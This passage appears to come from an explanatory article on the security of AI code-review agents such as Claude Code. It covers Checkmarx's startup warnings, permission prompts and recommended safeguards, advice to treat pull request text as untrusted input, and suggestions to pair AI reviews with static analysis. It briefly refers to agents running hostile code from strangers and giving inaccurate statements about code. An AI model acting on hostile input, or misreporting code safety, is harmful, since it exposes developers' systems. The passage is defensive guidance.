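According to Checkmarx, Claude Code warns users at startup that it can make mistakes and that they should not give it untrusted code. By default, it also asks permission before doing anything potentially dangerous. The warning about untrusted code is sensible for private projects but hard to follow on public ones, where the purpose of a review agent is to read code from strangers.

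Checkmarx recommends denying the assistant access to production systems and their passwords, requiring human confirmation for risky actions, and planning for mistaken confirmations. These measures limit the damage if the assistant runs hostile code, but they don't make its statements about code more accurate. The company also advises against relying on AI security reviews alone. It has an interest in that advice because it sells conventional scanning tools, but the experiments support it.

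GitHub and OWASP tell developers to treat pull request text as untrusted input. Thornton recommends adding static analysis findings to every AI review and reserving the double pass for code that handles authentication, cryptography or payments. Both measures are sensible starting points for a small project, since conventional analysers need few resources to run and the second review is limited to the files where a mistake would do the most harm.
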